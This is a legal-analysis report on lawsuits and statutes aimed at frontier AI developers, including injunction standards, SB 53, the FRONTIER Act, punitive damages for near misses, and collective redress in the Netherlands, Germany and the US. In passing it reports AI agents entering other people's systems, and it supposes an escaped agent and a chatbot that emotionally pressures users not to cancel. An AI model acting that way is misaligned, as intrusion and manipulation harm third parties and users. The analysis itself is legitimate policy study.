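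California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy. The court ruled that this was enough for standing, provided the work served the association's mission and was not just preparation for the lawsuit. Federal courts are much stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing". If the companies moved the case to federal court, a judge applying that rule might simply send it back to state court in San Francisco. The Illinois suit against Clearview was also sent back to state court.

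The companies can still argue that the Alliance for Secure AI diverted no resources because it exists to work on AI risk. That objection is weaker against Irreplaceable, which says it took resources from other work. One claimant with standing should be enough for the case to proceed, so the companies probably won't defeat the suit on this ground, though they could demand proof of the hours and money diverted.

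### How likely the harm is

An injunction is meant to prevent harm that is likely to occur or recur. The evidence that harm is likely is much stronger for some of the five practices than for others. Agents from two of the companies have repeatedly entered other people's systems, so a judge could reasonably expect it to happen again. A loss of control over superintelligence has never happened, so the evidence about it consists of forecasts.

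The executives' warnings help the nonprofits less than they appear to. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, and it would be awkward for Anthropic to dismiss its chief executive's warning. But Amodei's 25 percent estimate is an opinion about the future of AI as a whole, while a judge has to decide what Anthropic's next model is likely to do. The incidents at the start of the complaint also involve only OpenAI and Anthropic. To get an order against Google, Meta or SpaceX, the nonprofits need evidence about those companies.

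The nonprofits can reply that a court need not find a catastrophe probable before it acts. When a California judge decides whether to grant a temporary injunction, she weighs the claimant's chance of winning against the harm that each side would suffer in the meantime. A small chance of mass death could count for a great deal, but so could the harm from a freeze, including the loss of medical and scientific uses. The nonprofits' argument is serious, but a single judge would have to compare two quantities that experts cannot estimate to within a factor of ten.

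### What "more capable" means

People who disobey an injunction can face fines or jail, so the order must be clear about what it forbids. A ban on "more capable" models would not be clear, because a new model might write better code but worse French than the old one. Engineers can also make an existing model more capable without further training, by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer. And if a company's most capable system in November was one it had never released, outsiders would have nothing to compare later models against.

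A judge could replace the phrase with a measurable limit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. An order could similarly prohibit training runs above a fixed size. Compliance would be easy to check, but the order would miss improvements that need little computation and would prohibit some harmless models.

Conditions would work better than a freeze. The judge could bar a company from deploying agents with internet access until an outside expert had tested whether they stay within their limits, and could appoint that expert to report to the court. American judges have supervised prisons and school systems in this way for years, with mixed success. A judge would not need to understand how a neural network works, as the Dutch case over Grok showed. OpenAI also showed that stopping is technically possible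 when it paused training of its most capable models for part of September.

Even a well-drafted order would bind only the defendants. Chinese developers and American companies outside the suit could continue, which is the Trump administration's main argument against strict regulation. The nonprofits can answer that these five are among the leading developers, so delaying them would gain time, though how much is uncertain.

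Companies that slow down voluntarily face a different legal risk. Users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They argue that a joint slowdown restrains competition. A court-ordered slowdown would carry less antitrust risk, because the companies would be complying with an order rather than an agreement among themselves.

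### Whether a judge should decide this

California judges can refuse to apply the Unfair Competition Law if a case would require them to settle complex economic policy or do an agency's work. The companies will also point to the state's recent decisions on AI legislation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature had passed, and a freeze would go much further than that bill. The state then enacted SB 53, a less strict law that makes developers disclose their safety practices and does not limit how capable a model may be.

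A respectable legal reply draws on *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which California's Supreme Court distinguished a law that permits a practice from one that merely fails to prohibit it. Only the first kind protects a company from suit. SB 53 does not authorise anyone to build a dangerous model. Legislators also wrote the nuisance statute, so a judge who applies that statute is following their instructions.

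The nonprofits can also point out that the court has no regulator to defer to, because Congress has given no agency the power to decide whether a company may train a more capable model. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), by contrast, the US Supreme Court rejected a federal nuisance claim over greenhouse gases because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate them. In September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timeline or sanction.

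A court still looks very unlikely to order a complete freeze, because that request has the weakest evidence behind it and would intrude most on policy. An order against deploying agents that break into other people's systems is more realistic, at least against the two companies whose agents have done it. The nonprofits would probably see this as a small part of what they asked for, but it would be the first court order to impose a safety condition on frontier agents.

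### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The two best-known state statutes on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), leave it to public enforcers to seek penalties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents |
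| Who can seek penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Private suits | None for penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation | The Act creates no private right of action |

The penalties alone are too small to deter violations. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million, which is less than a millionth of the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion. An attorney general could count several violations in one case, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine. But a company that saved $30 million by skipping tests it had promised would still be $20 million ahead after paying the maximum for ten violations.

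SB 53 leaves some room for private claims. It reserves civil penalties for the attorney general, but someone who sues under the Unfair Competition Law seeks an injunction, not a penalty. SB 53 also lacks a clause like the one in California's general privacy law, which expressly prevents people from using most of that law's rules as the basis for a suit under another law. A nonprofit that had lost resources could therefore argue that a developer's breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice, and ask a judge to order the developer to publish or follow its framework. The developer would answer that the legislature meant the attorney general to be the only enforcer. It is uncertain whether the nonprofit's argument would succeed, but it would be asking for much less than a freeze, and a judge could easily check whether the developer had followed its published framework.

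Neither statute prevents an injured person from suing for negligence, and the duties in both could help show what a careful developer does. Claimants could rely on negligence per se, as some of the chatbot families do, if the statute was meant to prevent their kind of injury. If a developer promised in its framework to test whether a model can attack hospital computers but skipped the test, and the model later shut down a hospital, the promise would be strong evidence against the developer.

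The way legislators wrote these duties limits claimants in two ways. First, a developer largely writes its own framework, so a claimant has little to use if the developer promised little. Second, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A company could therefore argue that the statute was not meant to prevent the death of one teenager or the theft of one firm's data. Even then, a jury could consider the framework as ordinary evidence of what the company knew to be sensible.

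New York judges also treat the breach of a specific statutory duty as negligence in many cases. They may hesitate to do so with the RAISE Act, because its denial of a private right of action suggests that legislators wanted to keep these disputes away from juries.

### What federal law blocks so far

Federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, could end claims under any of these state laws, but so far Congress has passed no statute that overrides state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Addicting Info.

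President Trump has tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency lacks this authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group is right about the executive order, since a president cannot repeal a state statute. Its objection to the FTC's proposal is also strong, because the ban on unfair and deceptive practices was not written to displace state safety laws.

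A lawsuit can still bring about change without a judgment. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. The next month, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a narrower law that relies mostly on notices to the people affected.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a draft that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping pre-emption made it "net-negative as written".

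Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced it on 23 July and it went to committee. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the bill's targets. Generally applicable laws, which should include negligence and nuisance, would still apply.

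If the judge in the San Francisco suit ordered only outside audits, a company could call the order a new state duty on auditing, which is one of the bill's three areas. A more drastic order, an outright freeze, would fall outside all three. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would make this the only way for any "federal actor" to do so. A California judge is not a federal actor, so the nonprofits would still have a case, although the judge would have good reason to defer to the secretary.

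The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would raise penalties to $1 million a day for each violation, but private persons could not collect them. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general would enforce the duties, and a federal suit would pause any state suit over the same violations. A friendly administration could therefore shield a company by suing it first and settling cheaply, a weakness the Clean Water Act shares.

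Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Trahan now wants the bill to set a minimum, which would let states keep stricter laws, as Broadband Breakfast explains. Her change would preserve much more state law, but someone would still have to decide which of two different laws is stricter.

### Harm larger than the company

Damages are poorly suited to the dangers the nonprofits describe, even if every legal obstacle disappears. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion is about to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1.75 billion. If it could remove the danger by spending $5 billion on safety, it should, but the prospect of damages would not give it enough reason to do so.

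That is Shavell's problem of the injurer who cannot pay. The $1.75 billion is a high estimate because it assumes that victims are certain to sue and win. With a 30 percent chance of success, the expected liability falls to $525 million. A smaller developer worth $50 billion that posed the same risk would face at most $50 million, so the companies worth the least have the weakest reason to be careful. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed the people who might sue, the company would pay nothing.

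Insurance normally covers losses too large for one company, but Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which the nonprofits quote, warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making companies pay for such risks while they still can. He argues for punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The size of the award would depend on the uninsurable risk the developer took.

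For the invented company, ordinary damages cannot cover $8.25 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. Suppose the same fault also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a near miss, such as an agent that escapes and does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. Punitive damages of $82.5 billion for the near miss would add the missing $8.25 billion to the company's expected liability.

| | Catastrophe | Near miss |
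|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Harm | $10 trillion | $100 million |
| What the company would pay | $1.75 trillion (all it has) | $82.6 billion |
| Expected cost to the company | $1.75 billion | $8.26 billion |

The company now expects to pay about $10 billion and has good reason to spend $5 billion on safety. It could also pay $82.6 billion without going bankrupt. This solves the problem of limited assets and would give Hugging Face, or any other victim of an escaped agent, a strong claim.

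The proposal has serious practical difficulties. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the right punitive award would be $8.25 billion instead of $82.5 billion, and no expert could say with confidence which was correct. The proposal also fails for a danger that gives no warning, because there would be no near miss to punish.

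Existing law is another obstacle, so legislators would probably have to act. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which a claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence, whereas Weil would award them for risky conduct without such fault. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 825 times the loss. In 1993 the court did uphold an award 526 times the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. Weil's theory fits that reasoning, but the court later ruled that juries may not punish a company for harming people outside the case, which makes the theory much less secure.

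Companies would also have more reason to hide near misses. The problem would be worse if a reporting statute contained a clause like the one that left customers without a claim over hidden incidents in the British water companies ruling. Weil's approach therefore needs strong whistleblower protection and a right to sue over concealment.

He would also require developers to carry liability insurance that reflects the danger of their systems. An insurer that covered the full $10 trillion at a fair price would charge at least $10 billion, so the company would pay for the risk before releasing the model. To compete for customers, insurers would have to learn which precautions work, and they could refuse to cover a company that would not let them inspect it. Insurers would thus contribute technical expertise that claimants and judges lack.

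The objection is that no insurer could pay $10 trillion. One answer is that a company should not release a system too dangerous to insure. That is consistent, but it would let insurers decide which systems can be released, and they might refuse to cover safe ones because they had too little data to price them. The usual compromise is to cap liability, as American law does for nuclear power. Reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but their total liability is limited to roughly $16 billion per accident. The cap made the industry insurable by leaving losses above that amount to the public.

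Partial insurance would still be better than none. If the law required $100 billion of insurance, a developer worth $50 billion would have to find an insurer willing to examine it, and victims of a medium-sized disaster would receive more compensation. The remaining risk would need direct regulation.

### Protection in exchange for certification

Other writers would reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits in return for outside supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Developers who chose to join would be protected from tort claims (claims for wrongful injury) over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection law would not be affected.

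Ball's case rests on expertise and speed. AI changes faster than a government agency can write rules, and several certifying bodies could compete and try different methods. A certifier could inspect a company's training and internal use of models before anything went wrong, whereas a court usually examines a single accident years later. Ball also prefers to supervise companies as a whole, because any definition of "frontier model" soon becomes outdated. These are good reasons to have certifiers, but they do less to justify taking claims away from victims.

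If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a lenient certifier may win more business. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities for the banks that paid them. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and government oversight would help if the overseers were independent and competent. But a regulator too understaffed to check developers may also be unable to check certifiers.

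The protection would also apply to some of the strongest existing claims. A criminal who uses a model to empty bank accounts rarely has enough money to repay the victims, so the developer may be the only defendant worth suing. OpenAI could claim protection by describing the Tumbler Ridge shooting as user misuse, even though its monitoring system had flagged the shooter's account. A company could not claim protection if its agent hacked someone without any user's instruction, so the protection would be least useful to developers in the incidents that open the nonprofits' complaint.

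The FRONTIER Act adopts outside assessment but gives legal protection to the assessors rather than the developers. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organisations, which would be immune from most suits over a catastrophe. An injured person could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is sensible, because a small auditor could not survive a billion-dollar claim and might otherwise refuse the work. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence and its reputation.

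Certification could count as evidence that a developer took care, without blocking the claim. A company that had passed a demanding inspection could defend itself more easily, but a family could still show that the certifier had never learned about a flagged account. Legislators who want to offer more could protect certified companies from punitive damages but leave them liable for the victim's actual loss.

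## One AI harm in a Dutch, a German and a US court

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for €10 or $10 a month. When users press "cancel", the chatbot begs them not to leave it alone. In the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, one million users in each country give in and pay for five more months. Each loses €50 or $50, so the company takes €50 million or $50 million in each country.

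In both EU countries, the design breaches the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems if the harm counts as significant. An older consumer law gives users there the right to a refund. The Americans would rely on California consumer law, which the company's terms apply to all its American users. In this example, those terms contain no class waiver, and each court accepts that the claims are similar enough to decide together.

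### Who sues, and for whom

In the Netherlands, a foundation like The Privacy Collective could bring the case. Other organisations then have at least three months to file competing claims. The court decides which organisations are admissible and appoints one to lead the case. After that, users have at least a month to opt out.

German law is stricter about who can sue. The Bundesrat's *Verbandsklagenrichtlinienumsetzungsgesetz* (2023) allows group actions only by qualified entities from other EU countries and by listed consumer associations that get no more than 5 percent of their money from businesses. The claimant must show that at least 50 consumers could be affected. Once it has sued, nobody else can bring another group action over the same claims.

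German users have to register, but they can wait to see how the case is going, because registration stays open until three weeks after the court hearing ends. In a case against the energy company E.on, the judges indicated at a hearing on 24 August 2026 that they considered E.on's price clauses invalid. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *E.on Fernwärme* (2026) then urged customers to sign up, free of charge, by 14 September.

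An American case needs only one affected user and a law firm. The firm does not have to be non-profit or have any record of consumer work. If several firms file, the judge chooses which will represent the opt-out class.

### Fifty million or half a million

The company's liability depends far more on how many people receive money than on how badly it behaved.

| Who receives €50 or $50 | People | Cost to the company |
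|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 50m |
| Opt-in, if 2 percent register | 20,000 | 1m |
| Opt-in, at the rate in a German case against Vodafone (1.1 percent) | 11,000 | 0.55m |
| Opt-in, at the rate in the German Volkswagen case (about 17 percent) | 170,000 | 8.5m |
| Opt-out, if 10 percent claim and the company keeps the rest | 100,000 | 5m |
| The same, at the average American claim rate (4 percent) | 40,000 | 2m |
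| The same, at the rate in Facebook's face-recognition settlement (22 percent) | 220,000 | 11m |

The Vodafone case is the closest match. The company raised the price of home internet by €5 a month, which cost each customer about €60 a year. According to Particle News' *Hamm court halts Vodafone price hike redress case for EU ruling*, more than 110,000 people registered, out of around 10 million affected contracts.

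Many more people register when more money is at stake. More than 400,000 of about 2.4 million German owners joined an earlier kind of group action over Volkswagen's diesel software, and the settlement offered them €1,350 to €6,257 each. A group action over a chatbot that cost its users €50 each would probably get a response closer to that in the Vodafone case.

The 4 percent average claims rate in the FTC's 2019 study gives more weight to cases with many class members. In the median case, 9 percent of class members claimed, and at that rate the company would pay $4.5 million.

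Opt-out rules therefore make a large difference only if the company has to pay for people who never file a claim. If it can keep unclaimed money, an American settlement at the average claim rate costs it $2 million, much closer to the German result than to the full $50 million.

No Dutch court has yet awarded collective damages under the 2020 law, so the table has no Dutch rate. The threat of an award is still valuable to claimants, because a €50 million claim needs only a 1.1 percent chance of success to have the same expected value as a certain win for 11,000 registered Germans.

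### Proving why people stayed

The company will argue that many users changed their minds. Its own experiments would probably be the best evidence. Suppose that before the launch it showed some users the pleading chatbot and others an ordinary cancellation page, and that 90 of every 100 users left through the ordinary page but only 40 of every 100 left after talking to the chatbot. Of the 60 who stayed after talking to the chatbot, 10 would have stayed anyway, so the design kept the other 50. A court that accepted this would reduce the loss from 50 million to about 42 million.

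American lawyers could find out about the experiment through discovery without knowing that it existed, by asking for all the company's documents on cancellations. In Germany and the Netherlands, a claimant generally has to identify the documents it wants and persuade a judge that it needs them, so it might first have to learn of the experiment from a former employee or a regulator's report.

A German court can fine a company up to €250,000 for withholding documents, and can fine it repeatedly. That is a large sum compared with a liability of €550,000, but a company might prefer to pay it if it feared that American lawyers would use the same experiment to claim $42 million.

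The experiment shows how many users the design kept, but not which ones. An American expert could apply the average to the whole class, and a Dutch judge may set damages by category. German judges can estimate the total too, but the Berlin ruling against SOMI suggests some would want to know more about each user. The Bavarian court that dismissed a group action over advertising on Amazon's Prime Video was more helpful on this point. According to a headnote to BayObLG's *Urteil v. 17.07.2026* (2026), there is much to be said for making the company give its own account of what caused consumers' decisions.

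### Who pays if the case fails

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, and filing in federal court costs about $400. The class's lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever they recover, and get nothing if they lose, so most of the financial risk falls on the law firm. A company that wins still pays for its own defence, which gives it a reason to settle even weak claims.

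The losing side in a European court usually has to contribute to the winner's costs, but the amounts can be modest. Dutch courts award lawyers' fees at flat rates that cover only a fraction of the actual fees (Osborne Clarke, *The settlement of mass claims under the Dutch WAMCA*, 2026). If a claim is manifestly unfounded, the judge can multiply the amount by up to five. If the users win damages, the judge can order the company to pay their organisation's reasonable costs in full, so the company can't save money by refusing to settle.

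In Germany, court fees and the lawyers' fees that the loser must reimburse depend on the value of the case. According to Hogan Lovells, the law caps that value at €250,000 or €300,000, even if the claim is worth millions. Because of the cap, losing at first instance costs tens of thousands of euros rather than millions. The consumer centre that lost the Prime Video case, which affected about 17 million customers, has to pay the costs. The cap also limits what a winning organisation recovers, so it must find other funding for specialist lawyers and engineers.

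Dutch foundations rarely have millions of euros, and their lawyers are not allowed to work entirely for a success fee, so many foundations rely on litigation funders such as Innsworth, which take part of the proceeds. Dutch judges have several times accepted a share of 10 to 25 percent, according to Osborne Clarke's *Litigation funding in class actions under the WAMCA* (2026). German law bars a group action if the funder would receive more than 10 percent. Funders commonly asked for 25 to 30 percent when Germany introduced that limit.

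Suppose the chatbot case costs 3 million to bring in each country:

| Who takes the risk | Share | Payment if the case succeeds | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| American law firm | 25 percent of $50m | $12.5m | 24 percent |
| Dutch funder, high share | 25 percent of €50m | €12.5m | 24 percent |
| Dutch funder, low share | 10 percent of €50m | €5m | 60 percent |
| German funder, if 2 percent register | 10 percent of €1m | €0.1m | Cannot break even |

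An investor would want better odds than these because it may wait years for its money. In Germany, even if it were sure to win, the funder would not recover its money unless 600,000 of the million users registered. A German case would probably cost less than €3 million, but more than a thirtieth of that.

German group actions over small losses therefore depend on consumer organisations that receive public money. These organisations do not need to make a profit and have little reason to accept low settlements. But they are less independent than they look, because a government that disliked a case could cut their budgets.

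### The argument over outside funding

Alexander Morell and Daniel Schellenberg argue in *The Incentive Structure of Litigation Finance* (2026) that outside funding is indispensable. As BEUC summarises the paper, victims who each lost a little cannot easily organise themselves, so a funder organises them, supplies the money and spreads its risk across many cases. Without funders, companies would not have to pay for the harm they cause.

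The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) opposes this view. Its position statement, *Collective Enforcement of Rights*, says that outside funding is a key driver of potential misuse and that funders operate in a "nearly unregulated space". It also objects that funders take 20 to 50 percent of victims' damages, and that investors can use group actions to force law-abiding companies into negotiations.

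Wolters Kluwer's *Fact-checking the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry's (DIHK) position statement* replies that the chamber's claim about regulation is overstated, because Article 10 of the Representative Actions Directive already lets courts examine funding agreements and reject a claimant whose funding breaks the rules. It adds that Germany limits a funder's share to 10 percent, far below the shares the chamber complains about.

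The chamber is right that users lose part of their compensation. If a funder takes 25 percent, each chatbot user would get €37.50 instead of €50. But without a funded action, a user who lost €50 would usually get nothing.

How the funder calculates its share matters more. The contract in the British Mastercard case entitled the funder, Innsworth, to three times the nearly £60 million it had agreed to provide, according to Mills & Reeve. If a funder spent €3 million on the chatbot case on those terms, it could demand €9 million. A €10 million settlement would leave €1 million for one million users, or €1 each. A funder limited to 25 percent of the settlement would receive €2.5 million and leave them €7.50 each.

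Funding also affects which cases people bring. A funder can take a share of refunds but not of a court order to test a model or withdraw a dangerous feature. A suit for a million overcharged subscribers is therefore more attractive to a funder than a suit to prevent a serious accident, even if the accident would do far more harm.

Dutch judges questioned SOMI about its funding, and in other cases they have gone further. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled that one organisation was not independent enough, because the businesses that helped finance its case did almost all the work and shared in the proceeds. Judges have also made claimants against Mercedes and Google hand over their funding agreements, with the budget blacked out so that the companies could not see how long the claimants could afford to continue.

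The Court of Justice will consider the same problem in *Ius Omnibus III* (C-431/26). Ius Omnibus, a Portuguese consumer association, sued 12 banks in 2024 to recover what a cartel had cost consumers. Its funder is Augusta Ventures, according to MLex's *Portuguese litigation funding dispute detailed by EU's top court* (2026). The funder may not interfere in the case, and if the association wins, the Portuguese court will decide what amount is reasonable for the funder to receive. But the funder pays the association's board members, and the Portuguese court has asked whether EU law allows this.

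A ruling against Ius Omnibus would be a problem for any foundation whose directors depend on an investor for their pay. It would matter much less in Germany, where there are few funders. The case concerns competition law, so the ruling would not directly decide how organisations may fund suits over AI, but national judges would probably apply similar reasoning. A sensible ruling would let funders pay directors a fixed fee regardless of the outcome or whether they accept a settlement.

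Legislators are moving in different directions on third-party litigation funding. In November 2025, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, decided that binding EU rules on commercial funders were not needed for the time being, according to Law360's *EU rules out new regulation of third-party litigation funding* (2025). Business groups have since asked for such rules in BusinessEurope's *Joint Statement on Third Party Litigation Funding* (2026). Ireland still prohibits outside funding. In the United States, a New Jersey Assembly committee has approved a bill that would limit funders to 25 percent of the proceeds and forbid them to influence settlements.

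### Who checks the settlement

Suppose the chatbot company offers its American users a settlement of "up to $50 million" and will refund anyone who files a claim. The class's lawyers ask for a quarter of the advertised sum, or $12.5 million. If 4 percent of users claim, they receive $2 million in total, less than a sixth of the fee their lawyers requested.

Rule 23(e) of the federal court rules is meant to stop such deals. The judge must hold a hearing and may approve the settlement only if it is fair, reasonable and adequate. She must consider whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, how effectively the money will reach class members, how much the lawyers will be paid and when, and whether the deal treats members equitably. Any member may object. The company must also notify state and federal officials, who can object too.

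Judges sometimes approve bad settlements. In *Lowery v. Rhapsody* (2023), a music streaming company agreed to pay songwriters up to $20 million, but the songwriters claimed only a little over $50,000. The trial judge awarded their lawyers $1.7 million. An appeals court overturned the award, ruling that fees should reflect what the songwriters received.

A fixed fund avoids much of the problem. If the chatbot company paid a fixed $15 million, and lawyers and administration took $4 million, the remaining $11 million would be enough to credit $11 to every user's card. In May 2026, Apple agreed to a $250 million fund of this kind over iPhone advertisements for AI features, including an improved Siri, that it had not delivered. BEUC reported that buyers will receive between $25 and $95 each. Before costs, the fund could cover ten million payments of $25.

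European law requires a court or public authority to approve settlements, but Article 11 of the Representative Actions Directive lets each member state decide whether the court may reject a deal as unfair and whether consumers may refuse to be bound by it. According to BEUC, about a third of the 26 countries that have implemented the directive allow both, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Poland. Another third, including Sweden and Denmark, let courts reject unfair deals but don't let consumers opt out. Austria, Italy and Lithuania appear to allow neither.

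Germany, like the Netherlands, has both safeguards against unfair settlements. The court must refuse a settlement it does not consider appropriate in view of consumers' interests, and registered users have a month to withdraw from one it approves. BEUC wrongly places Germany among the countries where consumers can withdraw but the law does not expressly allow a court to reject an unfair settlement.

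The timing of settlements also protects German users. The parties can't conclude one until registration has closed, after the hearing, so a company can't buy off the whole group in the first few months. PwC's *Die Abhilfeklage kommt* points out that this also makes serious negotiations harder, because the company can't know before then how many people a deal would cover.

A Dutch judge must consider whether the compensation is reasonable and whether the company can pay it, and can suggest changes before deciding. If money remains after the payments, the company can ask for it back, but the judge must refuse unless it is sufficiently plausible that everyone entitled to a payment has received one or still can. The chatbot company could end up paying €50 million or €2 million, depending on how strictly judges apply that test.

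### How many cases there have been

Most of these European rules have had little use. Baker McKenzie (2025) reported in November 2025 that organisations had started "only a limited number of claims" under the directive. Each country lists the qualified entities that can sue at home, and the European Commission lists those that can sue across borders, so there is no simple total. Ireland has three qualified entities. In May 2025, the country's first representative action, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties against Microsoft over online advertising, received permission to start.

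The Netherlands has the most useful figures, although they include non-consumer cases. *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), the official evaluation of the Dutch law, counted 95 collective actions between January 2020 and April 2025. None had produced collective damages, and at least two had settled. In cases seeking damages or other commercial relief, courts had admitted only ten claims. Lawyers and judges told the researchers that uncertainty about admissibility removed the incentive to settle.

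The evaluation by Rijnhout and colleagues found no sign so far that the Dutch law attracts foreign claimants, and the number of collective actions appears to have fallen since it took effect. This weakens the common objection, raised by ECIPE (2025), that claimants would take their cases to the most permissive countries. The sums claimed have not fallen, however. BEUC describes research on 16 Dutch data protection cases with combined claims of more than €80 billion.

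Suits without a claim for money can move faster. The Austrian consumer law site verbraucherrecht.at (2026) lists an injunction case against the company behind the shopping app Temu over opaque recommendation systems and poor protection of minors. The case began in June 2025 and was settled nine months later.

By September 2026, Spain was the only member state that had not fully implemented the directive. Its parliament had postponed the deadline for amendments 53 times, up from 49 in June. BEUC attributes the delay mainly to political disagreement, and commentators point to disputes over opt-out claims and litigation funding. The European Commission sent Spain a formal warning in April, and the deadline to comply passed on 29 June, so the Commission can now ask the Court of Justice to impose financial penalties. Until Spain implements the directive, foreign companies face less risk from group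 claims there than in Portugal, where Ius Omnibus is already suing.

### The three systems compared

Refunds alone would not reliably deter the chatbot company in any of the three courts. The design brought in 50 million in each country. Even if the company saw a 30 percent chance of having to repay every user, it would expect to repay 15 million and keep 35 million on average. American courts can add punitive damages if the users prove fraud, and European regulators can impose fines.

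An early injunction might achieve more than any of the refunds. If a Dutch or German court stopped the pleading after one month, each user would lose €10 instead of €50, saving users €40 million in total.

| | Netherlands | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Up to €50m at stake, but no collective damages awarded so far | Weak: about €0.55m at the Vodafone registration rate | Up to $50m, but about $2m if only those who claim are paid |
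| Compensation | Potentially everyone, less any funder's share | Full refunds, but only for those who register | Usually part of the loss, less lawyers' fees |
| Speed | Slow: an average of 554 days to decide admissibility alone | Just over two years to a first judgment in the Prime Video case, which is now under appeal | A year from suit to settlement in the Anthropic case, and two to the first payments |
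| Abuse | Funders may control the claimant, though courts check for this | Low risk, because investors can earn so little | Lawyers may accept a poor deal for a good fee, unless the judge stops them |
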